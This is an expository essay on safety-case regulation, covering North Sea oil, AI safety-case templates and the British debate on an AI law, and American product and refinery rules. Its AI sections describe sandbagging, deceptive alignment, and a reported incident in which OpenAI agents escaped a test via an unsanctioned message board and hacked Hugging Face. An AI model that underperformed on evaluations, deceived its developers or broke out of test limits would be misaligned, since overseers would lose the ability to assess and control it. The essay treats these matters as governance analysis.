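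Habli and colleagues outline a possible study of aircraft software that would compare a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents required by DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Researchers would assess the engineers' understanding of how software failures could create hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. They might plausibly find that a more rigorous argument adds little for the wheel brakes of a piloted aircraft, a familiar problem, but reduces accidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system several times, so Habli and colleagues expect most progress to come from watching engineers at work on real projects.

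Accident statistics do not show whether safety cases prevent major accidents. *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012) cites a 2006 study for HSE that found no direct evidence that the similar regime for major onshore sites, in force since 1999, was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected any, because such accidents are too rare. A more favourable 2003 literature review, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had improved the way companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely the opinions of people in the industry.

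Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that a safety-case regime works only when several conditions are all met. The company must manage hazards systematically, involve its workers, and make its case to a regulator that can reject it. The law must also impose a general duty to reduce risk, such as ALARP. Without that duty, a company could carry out the required hazard study, miss an obvious danger and still claim to have complied. The duty also lets the regulator reject a weak safeguard that no specific rule forbids.

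Above all, Hopkins wants the regulator to be competent, independent and well funded. Governments often pass the legislation and assume that is enough. Hopkins blames the Nimrod failure on the lack of outside scrutiny, since the safety case never went to an external regulator. This is compatible with Haddon-Cave's demand for safety cases written in-house. The people who know the aircraft should write the case, and somebody with no stake in it should check it. For the Nimrod, an outside company wrote the case and the military approved it internally.

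A regulator has to keep checking installations after accepting their safety cases. In the early 2000s HSE inspectors began to suspect that North Sea platforms were deteriorating, although every operator needed an accepted safety case. HSE then examined about 100 installations and published the results in 2007. The main structures were in reasonable condition, but other parts, such as pipes and valves, were deteriorating. Maintenance varied widely, even between platforms belonging to the same company, and some operators struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for work. HSE also found that senior managers did not fully understand the danger of running a platform with degraded safety equipment.

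Paterson thinks these findings reflect problems in how companies and the regulator put the safety case into practice, and do not discredit the safety case itself. Nor is it obvious to Paterson that any other system would work better. The findings do show that an accepted case can diverge from the actual platform for years. Paterson concludes that the regulator should concentrate on what operators are failing to see, which Paterson considers much easier than writing detailed rules for such a complex industry. This still takes inspectors who can talk to a company's risk managers as equals, and Hopkins expects that governments will have to pay them much more than regulators have traditionally earned.

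## Safety cases for frontier AI and the British debate on requiring them

Unlike the operator of an oil platform, an AI company can release its product in Britain without a safety case that a regulator has accepted. Yet British researchers, some of them employed by the government, have done much of the work on what a safety case for an AI model should contain.

### From British industry to AI models

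Two papers from 2024 introduced safety cases to AI researchers. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors presented the safety case as a method that six British industries already used. They described four arguments a developer could make: that the model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, that it would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

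Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a case of the first kind, an inability argument. The developer sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and presents evidence that its model has not crossed them. Buhl and colleagues did not claim such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its staff have since helped outline several arguments, which Feakins and colleagues list, including one about safeguards against misuse and another that relies on "debate", a training method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written safety cases into their safety frameworks.

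### An argument that a model is a poor hacker

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one of the most detailed examples. It shows how a developer could argue that its model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The template uses an inability argument because this is the simplest kind and developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

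In their template, Goemans and colleagues assume that an outside authority has weighed the model's benefits and decided how much risk is "unacceptable". They state this threshold in words because they think nobody can yet measure frontier AI against a numerical one.

The developer then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks it lists threat scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. It has to test the model on at least the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. This assumption is less reliable for AI than for people, because a model may fail a task that experts find easy and do well on one they find hard.

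In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", roughly someone with technical skills but no security background. This person wants to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer cannot test its model on a real grid, so it uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The numbers in the table are invented, but the steps and their weak points come from the template.

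| Step | What the developer writes | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The model cannot make a non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may overlook an easier scenario |
| Proxy test | A model that scores below an apprentice on 100 challenges cannot give that much help | The developer may pick challenges that its model is bad at |
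| Baseline | Using only internet search, non-experts solve 10 challenges and apprentices solve 40 | People in a study may try less hard than real attackers |
| Result | The model solves 25 | The testers may make mistakes |
| Full effort | Better prompts, tools and extra training would not raise the score much | Attackers may have better training data than the testers |

The claim allows the model to give some help. The model solves 25 of the 100 challenges and a non-expert solves 10, but the developer only has to show that the model stays below the apprentice's 40. The gap of 15 between the model and the apprentice is too large to put down to chance. The proxy test is more doubtful, because the developer has to assume that a score on practice systems predicts success against real ones, much as the pump example from the offshore platform assumed that two barriers fail independently. The template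 at least requires the developer to write the assumption down and support it with experiments or expert opinion.

The last step is the hardest to finish. Testers have to keep improving the prompts, giving the model new tools and training it on solved examples until further effort improves the results little. If a customer builds software six months after release that lets the same model solve 45 challenges, the claim becomes false even though the model hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds as a partial remedy. With a threshold of 20 instead of 40, this model would have failed its test before release.

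A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Extra training on solved challenges offers some protection, since a model would struggle to keep hiding an ability that the training rewards. But Goemans and colleagues list ways this check could fail too.

They also admit that the template treats every claim as either true or false. They suggest attaching a probability to each one, which would make the result less reassuring. If each of the five steps in the table has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If a step failed, the model might still be harmless, but the developer would not have shown that it was.

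Developers of the strongest models can now hardly use this argument for cyberattacks. According to the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system that can do that unaided can presumably help a novice do it. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well, and both claims are harder to test. Goemans and colleagues had described attacks by autonomous AI systems as speculative and left them for later research.

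### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, welcome the AI researchers' interest in safety cases but think they have adopted the name and omitted much of the method. If so, the AI researchers cannot cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power or aviation as a reason to use them.

Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases begin only once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but their case for safety also cites design decisions they made years earlier to prevent accidents. An AI developer could similarly explain which dangerous material it kept out of the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read. The safety case would then continue until the company retired the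 model.

The Hugging Face attack supports this complaint. It happened during a test, and a safety case about release treats a test only as a source of evidence. According to the House of Commons letter, the agents escaped the test's limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. A safety case for the model's whole life would have had to include the test itself as a hazard and give evidence that the agents could not get out.

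Feakins and colleagues also found that the cyberattack template has no argument connecting its claim about novel attacks to the evidence for it. Developers cannot list scenarios for these attacks, so the evidence is instead that the developer monitors for them, has a policy for revising the safety case, and has a procedure for taking the model offline quickly.

The missing step matters because monitoring can show, at best, that the developer would notice a novel attack and could stop it before it did serious harm, not that the model poses no risk of such attacks. Writing that step down makes the doubts about it obvious. An attack may be over before anyone responds, the developer will be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues list all of these problems and say that a full safety case would have to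 deal with them, but they don't list them where a reader of the diagram would look for them.

Some other complaints concern how older ideas are used. Clymer and co-authors suggested reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. They also object to Clymer's suggestion that safety-case arguments could eventually become fixed standards, because the method is supposed to fit the argument to each system. This last objection seems too strict. Rushby argued that a good standard for aircraft software already contains a generic safety case, and once several developers have made the same argument successfully, a committee could reasonably write it down as a standard.

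Feakins and colleagues make a stronger argument about organisations. They read a 2025 AISI paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, but they think such arguments matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand. Piper Alpha had a permit system and the Nimrod had a safety case, and both failed largely because of how people worked.

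Feakins and colleagues also question what AI researchers count as a hazard. Clymer and co-authors concentrate on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model accidentally trained to pursue the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars. An engineer would normally log the hazard as soon as somebody noticed it and rate its severity separately, so that a small version of the problem could serve as a warning.

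### The York alternative

The alternative argument, drawn in GSN, starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Two hazardous events appear beneath this goal. The first is the model helping somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims during training while pursuing different ones.

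For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and after release. In the weapons branch, filtering the training data would belong to development, software that blocks dangerous requests to deployment, and monitoring how people use the model to the period after release. Each claim ends in a reference to data or results, which Feakins and colleagues take from published AI safety research. The diagram also has markers for the level of confidence in a claim and for unfinished parts.

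This structure makes it harder to leave out a stage than the cyberattack template does. If a developer has done nothing about deceptive alignment during training, the diagram contains an empty box. But the structure doesn't ensure that the evidence in the other boxes is good. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a blade's thickness affects its strength, but AI developers mostly cannot predict how a training decision will affect a particular behaviour. The development stage will therefore provide less evidence than it does in aviation, and the safety case will have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

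AI researchers can also say that they never promised a complete safety case. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept and wrote that a case covering every risk throughout a frontier model's life did not seem feasible. They noted that decisions before deployment, such as whether to train a model, also need assurance, and they hoped that templates for single arguments would serve as building blocks. Feakins and colleagues have doubts about this approach because an early training decision can affect every later stage. However, the York argument is also a sketch and covers only two hazards.

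This defence works for a research paper but is less convincing from a company about to release a model, since the company made the earlier decisions and should have records of them.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, proposes that companies instead publish the evidence for and against serious risk. A risk report would cover safety incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews, and questions the evidence cannot settle. It would not have to reach a verdict. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would review the report and comment on anything the company had redacted.

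Greenblatt's main reason, which is close to Leveson's, is that researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to think less clearly about whether it is. He expects the effect to be worse in AI because a company that failed to make a good safety case probably wouldn't stop. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most.

Greenblatt considers the obvious reply, which is about the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, neither safety nor danger can be proved. If the company has to prove safety, the natural conclusion is that it should wait, but if critics have to prove danger, the company will go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden. But he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones, and he doesn't expect pointing this out to be enough to make anybody act. He would let a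 company include a safety case in its risk report, where outsiders could criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", a familiar failure in which the document becomes a rubber stamp. This is a good defence of safety cases as engineers are supposed to write them. But Greenblatt is predicting how AI companies will write them under commercial pressure, and the Nimrod's safety case suggests that he may be right.

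Much of the disagreement depends on whether anybody can reject a safety case. HSE can keep a platform closed until the operator fixes its safety case, whereas Greenblatt assumes that nobody will stop the AI company. According to a comment under his post, the comparison would look quite different if somebody evaluated safety cases and could hold up a company's work. Risk reports also need not wait for a new release, according to another comment, so in this respect they may be closer to what Feakins and colleagues want than most AI safety cases are.

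Dillon Bowen and colleagues raised a different objection in a 2025 paper, arguing that companies should report test results both with and without safeguards. They read a 1997 British military standard as allowing testers to stop once they have confirmed one compelling safety case. A developer could then show that its safeguards block dangerous requests and never report what the model can do without them. That information would matter if somebody stole the model and removed the safeguards.

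Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable. The Ministry of Defence manages the safety of its equipment until it goes out of service, and safety engineers have criticised "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody looks at again, since at least 2008. Their answer deals with how long testing should continue, but only partly with how much a company should report. A thorough hazard analysis would include theft of the model, and the developer would then have to say what a thief could do with it. But this depends on the developer thinking of theft, whereas Bowen's rule would require the results whether or not it did.

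### The case for a British law

No British authority can reject an AI developer's safety case, because Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out the consequences. AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation to test models. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

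According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, MPs had already found in the institute's early days that it could not get some developers' models for testing before release, although developers had agreed at a summit in November 2023 to provide access. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, most frontier developers made further commitments, including testing before deployment. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to enforce these commitments, and complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models.

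Ministers have been reluctant to legislate. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer said the government was passing a cybersecurity law but had hesitated over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed the hesitation to a fear of impeding growth and to the example of Europe, where the peer thought regulation had damaged innovation.

The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a new law and an oversight body that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The report's 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on both AI developers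 and organisations that use AI, and ministers had two months to respond (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

The business committee also invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. One question it published beforehand, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether the law should require safety testing before release or let companies decide which models need independent tests. The session on 13 October began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

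The committee's November report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI, six of which concern things British law has long provided for offshore platforms.

| Gap in the arrangements for AI | What applies to an offshore platform |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | The operator must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable |
| No statutory power of access to models | Inspectors may enter and examine the platform |
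| No independent verification of safety claims | HSE assesses the safety case |
| No safety evidence required before release | Nobody may operate the platform until HSE accepts the safety case |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The operator must report dangerous occurrences |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | HSE can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury |

The other four gaps are weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Stronger controls on training and internal use would cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack, while a law covering only release would not.

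The missing thresholds are a problem for the method that AISI helped to develop, because the cyberattack template relies on somebody outside the company having decided how much risk is acceptable, and nobody in Britain has. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government has interpreted AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms, but that interpretation doesn't specify how much prevention is enough. A developer that followed the template today would have to set its own threshold before it could complete the top-level claim. The committee thinks such decisions belong to the government, which answers to Parliament.

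A rule requiring safety evidence before release would also need someone to read the evidence and reject bad cases. AISI has much of the necessary expertise, and ministers could give it that power. But the committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI depends on, and companies may share less with a body that can block their products. HSE faces a similar tension with oil companies, though it can use its legal powers when cooperation fails.

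The committee thinks no single measure would be enough, so it proposes five that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most British of these because it resembles the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act. If Parliament also put the burden of proof on the accused, as that Act does, AI developers would have a strong reason to write down their safety arguments before anything went wrong.

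Such a duty would need careful wording, because nobody can prevent every harm from a model that millions of people use for any purpose they like. The 1974 duty is workable because it requires only what is reasonably practicable, and because inspectors and courts can usually compare an employer with others in the same trade. AI has much less established practice to compare with, so early court cases would depend heavily on expert witnesses.

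Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told senior MPs on 30 November that humans must remain in control of AI. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, sets out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published. An independent check is of limited use to the public if the company decides which parts people can read.

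Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". Britain will lead that conversation when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. So for now, London-based Google DeepMind includes safety cases in its safety framework voluntarily, and the European Code of Practice comes closer to requiring them than British law does.

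A practical argument for this order is that, as the committee notes, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law. Britain did regulate foreign-owned oil platforms, including Piper Alpha, which the American company Occidental ran, but Occidental could not move its oil field. An AI company that dislikes a British requirement can withhold its model from British customers, and a British regulator could do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download. An international agreement might help with both problems if the United States and China joined it. In the meantime, Britain could still require safety cases from companies that want to sell their models there.

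## The United States: detailed rules, self-certification and the courts

An American company can sell most dangerous products without first persuading an official that they are safe. Aircraft and nuclear reactors do need approval first, and American engineers developed elaborate risk calculations for both.

### Engineering codes that become law

On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot through three floors and the roof. The explosion and fire killed 58 people. No American state had a legal code for boilers at the time, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Massachusetts appointed a five-man board to write one and published it in 1908.

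ASME began work on a national code in 1911, at the suggestion of its president, who also ran a boiler company. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee, and ASME involved manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies. The first edition, published in 1915, had 114 small pages. ASME reports that by 2001 the code filled 28 books and more than 16,000 pages, and that 49 states had adopted parts of it by law.

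Private experts play a similar role in Germany. European makers may depart from a harmonised standard, but the ASME code is normally compulsory once an American state has adopted it. An inspector, who often works for an insurance company, checks a pressure vessel during manufacture, and the maker stamps it to show that it meets the code.

### Car makers certify themselves

Under a 1966 law, the federal government sets safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify on a label in each car that it meets them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve new models. It buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if a car fails a standard or has a dangerous defect that no standard covers.

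Self-certification works best when the maker and the government can run the same test and get the same answer. The brake standard for passenger cars requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, with a force of no more than 500 newtons on the pedal. This kind of precision is a legal requirement, because the 1966 law requires "objective" standards. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule that would have led to airbags, because NHTSA had specified the crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could get different results from the same car.

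### Rules that can survive a lawsuit

American agencies write rules expecting to defend them in court. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and explains its final decision. Companies, unions or campaigners can then sue, and judges can strike the rule down if the agency's reasons are inadequate or it has exceeded its powers.

A dispute over benzene, which causes leukaemia, shows how demanding this can be. OSHA tried to cut the workplace limit to one part per million, but in 1980 the Supreme Court overturned it because the agency had not proved a "significant risk". The court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. OSHA lowered the limit seven years later, after international researchers estimated that exposure to 10 to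 100 parts per million caused 170 extra leukaemia cases per 1,000 workers (Steinzor 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*).

An agency that expects court challenges has good reason to prefer a rule with a clear test and solid evidence behind it. Lawyers can find far less to dispute in a 70-metre stopping distance than in a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Court defeats can also discourage an agency from writing rules at all. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that such defeats pushed NHTSA towards recalls, which require evidence about only one defective model. Judges can protect safety rules too. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped NHTSA from scrapping its requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not properly explained its decision.

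### Lawsuits after the accident

A jury can find a car defective even if it meets every federal standard. In 1972 a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. The federal standard on fuel leaks did not yet cover rear collisions. The jury heard that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the fuel tank in crashes at up to 38 miles per hour. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

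Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for such decisions in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. An owner is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss.

Suppose a $40 guard on a saw would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $300,000 injury. The expected loss is $30, so the owner may leave the guard off. Under the British rule of gross disproportion, the owner would have to fit it even if the rule required spending only up to twice the expected loss, or $60. In practice, American juries rarely do this arithmetic, and they decide after seeing the injured person.

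The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage companies from writing about the dangers that remain in their products. An injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents, and a memo explaining why the company left out a $15 part is strong evidence against it. American companies may therefore be reluctant to write documents like British safety cases, which contain many explanations of this kind.

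### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

Airliners need type approval, meaning an authority must approve the design before anyone may sell the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

The permitted chance of a failure depends on how bad its consequences would be. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while one with "major" effects may happen once in 100,000. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would respond correctly within a few seconds.

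In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not report it. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail, and the FAA officials deciding how to train pilots did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

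The rule about failure rates was strict enough, but an assumption about pilots was weak, and the people best placed to challenge it worked for Boeing. A law passed in 2020 tightened the FAA's control over these employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, but Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate work to them. Ending delegation would have required the FAA to hire a great many engineers.

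### Calculating the chance of a reactor accident

Early nuclear licensing relied on deterministic rules. The operator had to show that the emergency systems could handle a fixed list of accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, even if one component failed. It did not have to calculate how likely the accidents were.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, calculated how likely serious reactor accidents were. Its engineers drew event trees, which begin with a fault and branch each time a safety system works or fails. In an invented example, a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The core is then damaged once in 100,000 years. If the containment building also fails in one of every ten such accidents, a large release of radioactive material happens once in a million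 years. The engineers estimated each system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts and added up the results for many such sequences.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for a country with 100 reactors. Small leaks and human mistakes contributed much more to this risk than the giant pipe break that had dominated licensing. But the study's summary compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites, which made the numbers look far more certain than they were. A review in 1978 supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes partly melted the core at Three Mile Island, which was the kind of accident the study had identified as a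 greater risk than a giant pipe break.

The NRC now uses these calculations alongside its deterministic rules and the 1986 safety goals. Suppose an operator wants to test a backup valve less often, which would raise the yearly chance of core damage from 20 to 20.5 in a million. NRC guidance treats an increase below one in a million as very small. To get approval, the operator must still show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

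### Deepwater Horizon

Offshore oil had neither that kind of analysis nor enough inspectors. On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, 16 were seriously injured and nearly 5 million barrels of oil spilled (Meshkati, 2016, *The "Safety Case" Regulatory Regime*).

BP had removed heavy drilling mud from the well before sealing it with a final cement plug, and workers misread a pressure test that should have warned them of gas. Federal rules did not require that test or explain how to interpret it. The agency in charge also collected the government's oil revenue, and after the accident its successor had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities. Steinzor reports that they mainly checked hardware, while safety experts blamed most major accidents on human error. BP's Gulf spill plan discussed the effects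 on walruses, which do not live there.

Liability had not prevented the accident either. The law capped an oil company's liability for economic losses from a spill at $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken certain rules. *BP Catastrophe*, a white paper on the spill, argues that liability and regulation are supposed to work together, and that limits on lawsuits had weakened liability. In 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent, and the next year the company agreed to a settlement of $20.8 billion. The prospect of such a penalty could have influenced the crew's decisions in 2010 only if somebody at BP had expected the well to blow out.

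### Should America import the safety case?

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended adding an approach "similar to the 'safety case'" to existing rules (quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*). Rena Steinzor, a law professor who was president of the Center, became one of the idea's strongest critics.

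Steinzor's best argument is that American regulators lack the capacity to review safety cases. British safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and somebody competent has to read them. She thought even a minimally effective American version would need vastly more inspectors, which Congress was unlikely to fund. The public would also have to trust regulators and companies, because Britain keeps offshore safety cases confidential, whereas American pollution permits are open to anyone.

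She is less convincing on the British numbers. She treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as the protection Britain requires, although it is only HSE's upper limit. She also says Britain limits spending to about $1.6 million per life saved, far below the $8.8 million at which the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life. But elsewhere she says British guidance generally uses six times the value of a life, which would be about $9.5 million.

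Steinzor preferred proven "failsafe" technology, open records, and serious civil and criminal penalties. She pointed out that BP had long experience with the British system and still failed in the Gulf. This shows that writing safety cases in one country does not ensure good practice in another, but it is weaker evidence about what a regulator with the power to reject BP's plans might have achieved.

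American agencies must also generally show that a major rule's benefits justify its costs. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost‐Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, explains why this is hard for rare disasters. The North Sea had two accidents with large loss of life in eight years of the 1980s and none in the following 25. If the accident rate had never changed, the chance that both would fall in the first eight of those 33 years would be (8/33)², or about 6 percent. This suggests that the rate fell, but people chose the eight-year period because they knew it contained both accidents. Injury data are more plentiful but mostly reflect falls and other routine accidents. Hopkins prefers figures on oil and gas leaks, which can lead to explosions. Significant and major leaks in British waters had at least halved since 1992, though other industry improvements may explain part of the decline.

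The government chose a compromise. Offshore operators must now have a safety and environmental management system, under a rule that made an oil industry standard compulsory, much as states had done with the ASME code. Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, notes that the new regime borrows many principles from North Sea safety cases. But operators do not need a regulator to accept a safety case before they start work.

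### The Chevron fire

The debate moved to onshore plants after 6 August 2012, when a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Vapour engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules or fines, found that over the previous ten years Chevron's own experts had repeatedly recommended inspecting every part of such piping.

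California already required refineries to analyse their hazards. Chevron's 2009 analysis did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak, and it listed safeguards without checking whether they worked. Inspectors did not cite the company for failing to check, because the rule did not require it to. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) calls such rules "activity-based", since a company can comply by completing the task, however badly. It recommends that California adopt the principles of the safety case, including a duty to reduce risks to ALARP and a regulator able to reject a company's plans.

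The board voted two to one in January 2014 to postpone its decision. Industry groups warned of "complexity and uncertainty", and a former chairman quoted Leveson's view that there was too little objective evidence for the safety case, according to Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014). The United Steelworkers union also wanted much more work done before anyone considered the model for California, the Center for Public Integrity reported. One of the two members who voted for delay said she was "90 percent sure" she wanted a new regime, according to KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014).

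### Do American refineries lose three times as much?

In support of the agency's proposal, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* reported that American refineries' financial losses from accidents were at least three times those of refineries abroad. An Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2010) had put the ratio at four.

The figure of three came from a 2006 draft by the insurer Swiss Re, which compared the United States with an "EU cluster". The cluster included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states and Egypt as well as Europe. These countries did not share one regulatory system, so the comparison cannot show what safety cases achieve. Financial losses can also depend heavily on a few huge accidents, and the draft appeared 15 months after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people.

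The industry answered that refineries had fewer injuries per worker than manufacturing as a whole. This evidence was no better, since Texas City also had a low injury rate before the explosion. A broader study, *Regulatory approaches* (2017), compared major incidents, spills and deaths in the United States, Britain, Norway and Australia, and could not conclude that either system was superior.

The CSB had a stronger argument based on domestic data. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 234 reportable accidents at American refineries between 2000 and 2010, more than in any other industry, although refineries were only about 1 percent of the sites in its accident-prevention programme. These figures are evidence of a serious safety problem at refineries, but they do not show which regulatory system would solve it.

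### What California adopted

The board unanimously approved its report in November 2014. By then California had drafted stricter rules of its own, and the board praised them for addressing many of the report's concerns (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire*, 2014).

The final rule, adopted in 2017, requires much more than the old one. Refineries must study how corrosion and other processes damage their equipment, analyse whether safeguards are effective, and involve front-line workers in decisions. They must also consider safety measures in order of effectiveness. For a pipe like Chevron's, replacing the steel with a more resistant alloy would come before relying on workers to spot a leak. The rule includes much of a safety case's content but lacks its main sanction, because a refinery may operate without the regulator first accepting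 its analysis.

An oil industry association challenged even this version in court in 2019, arguing among other things that the rule was unclear and unnecessary. State agencies settled and proposed amendments. One would narrow the definition of a "major change", which triggers extra analysis, to changes that take a process outside its established safe operating limits. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes the amendments as clarifications that would cost all 11 refineries together about $21,000. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* presents them as a retreat, which seems right, because fewer changes would need the extra analysis.

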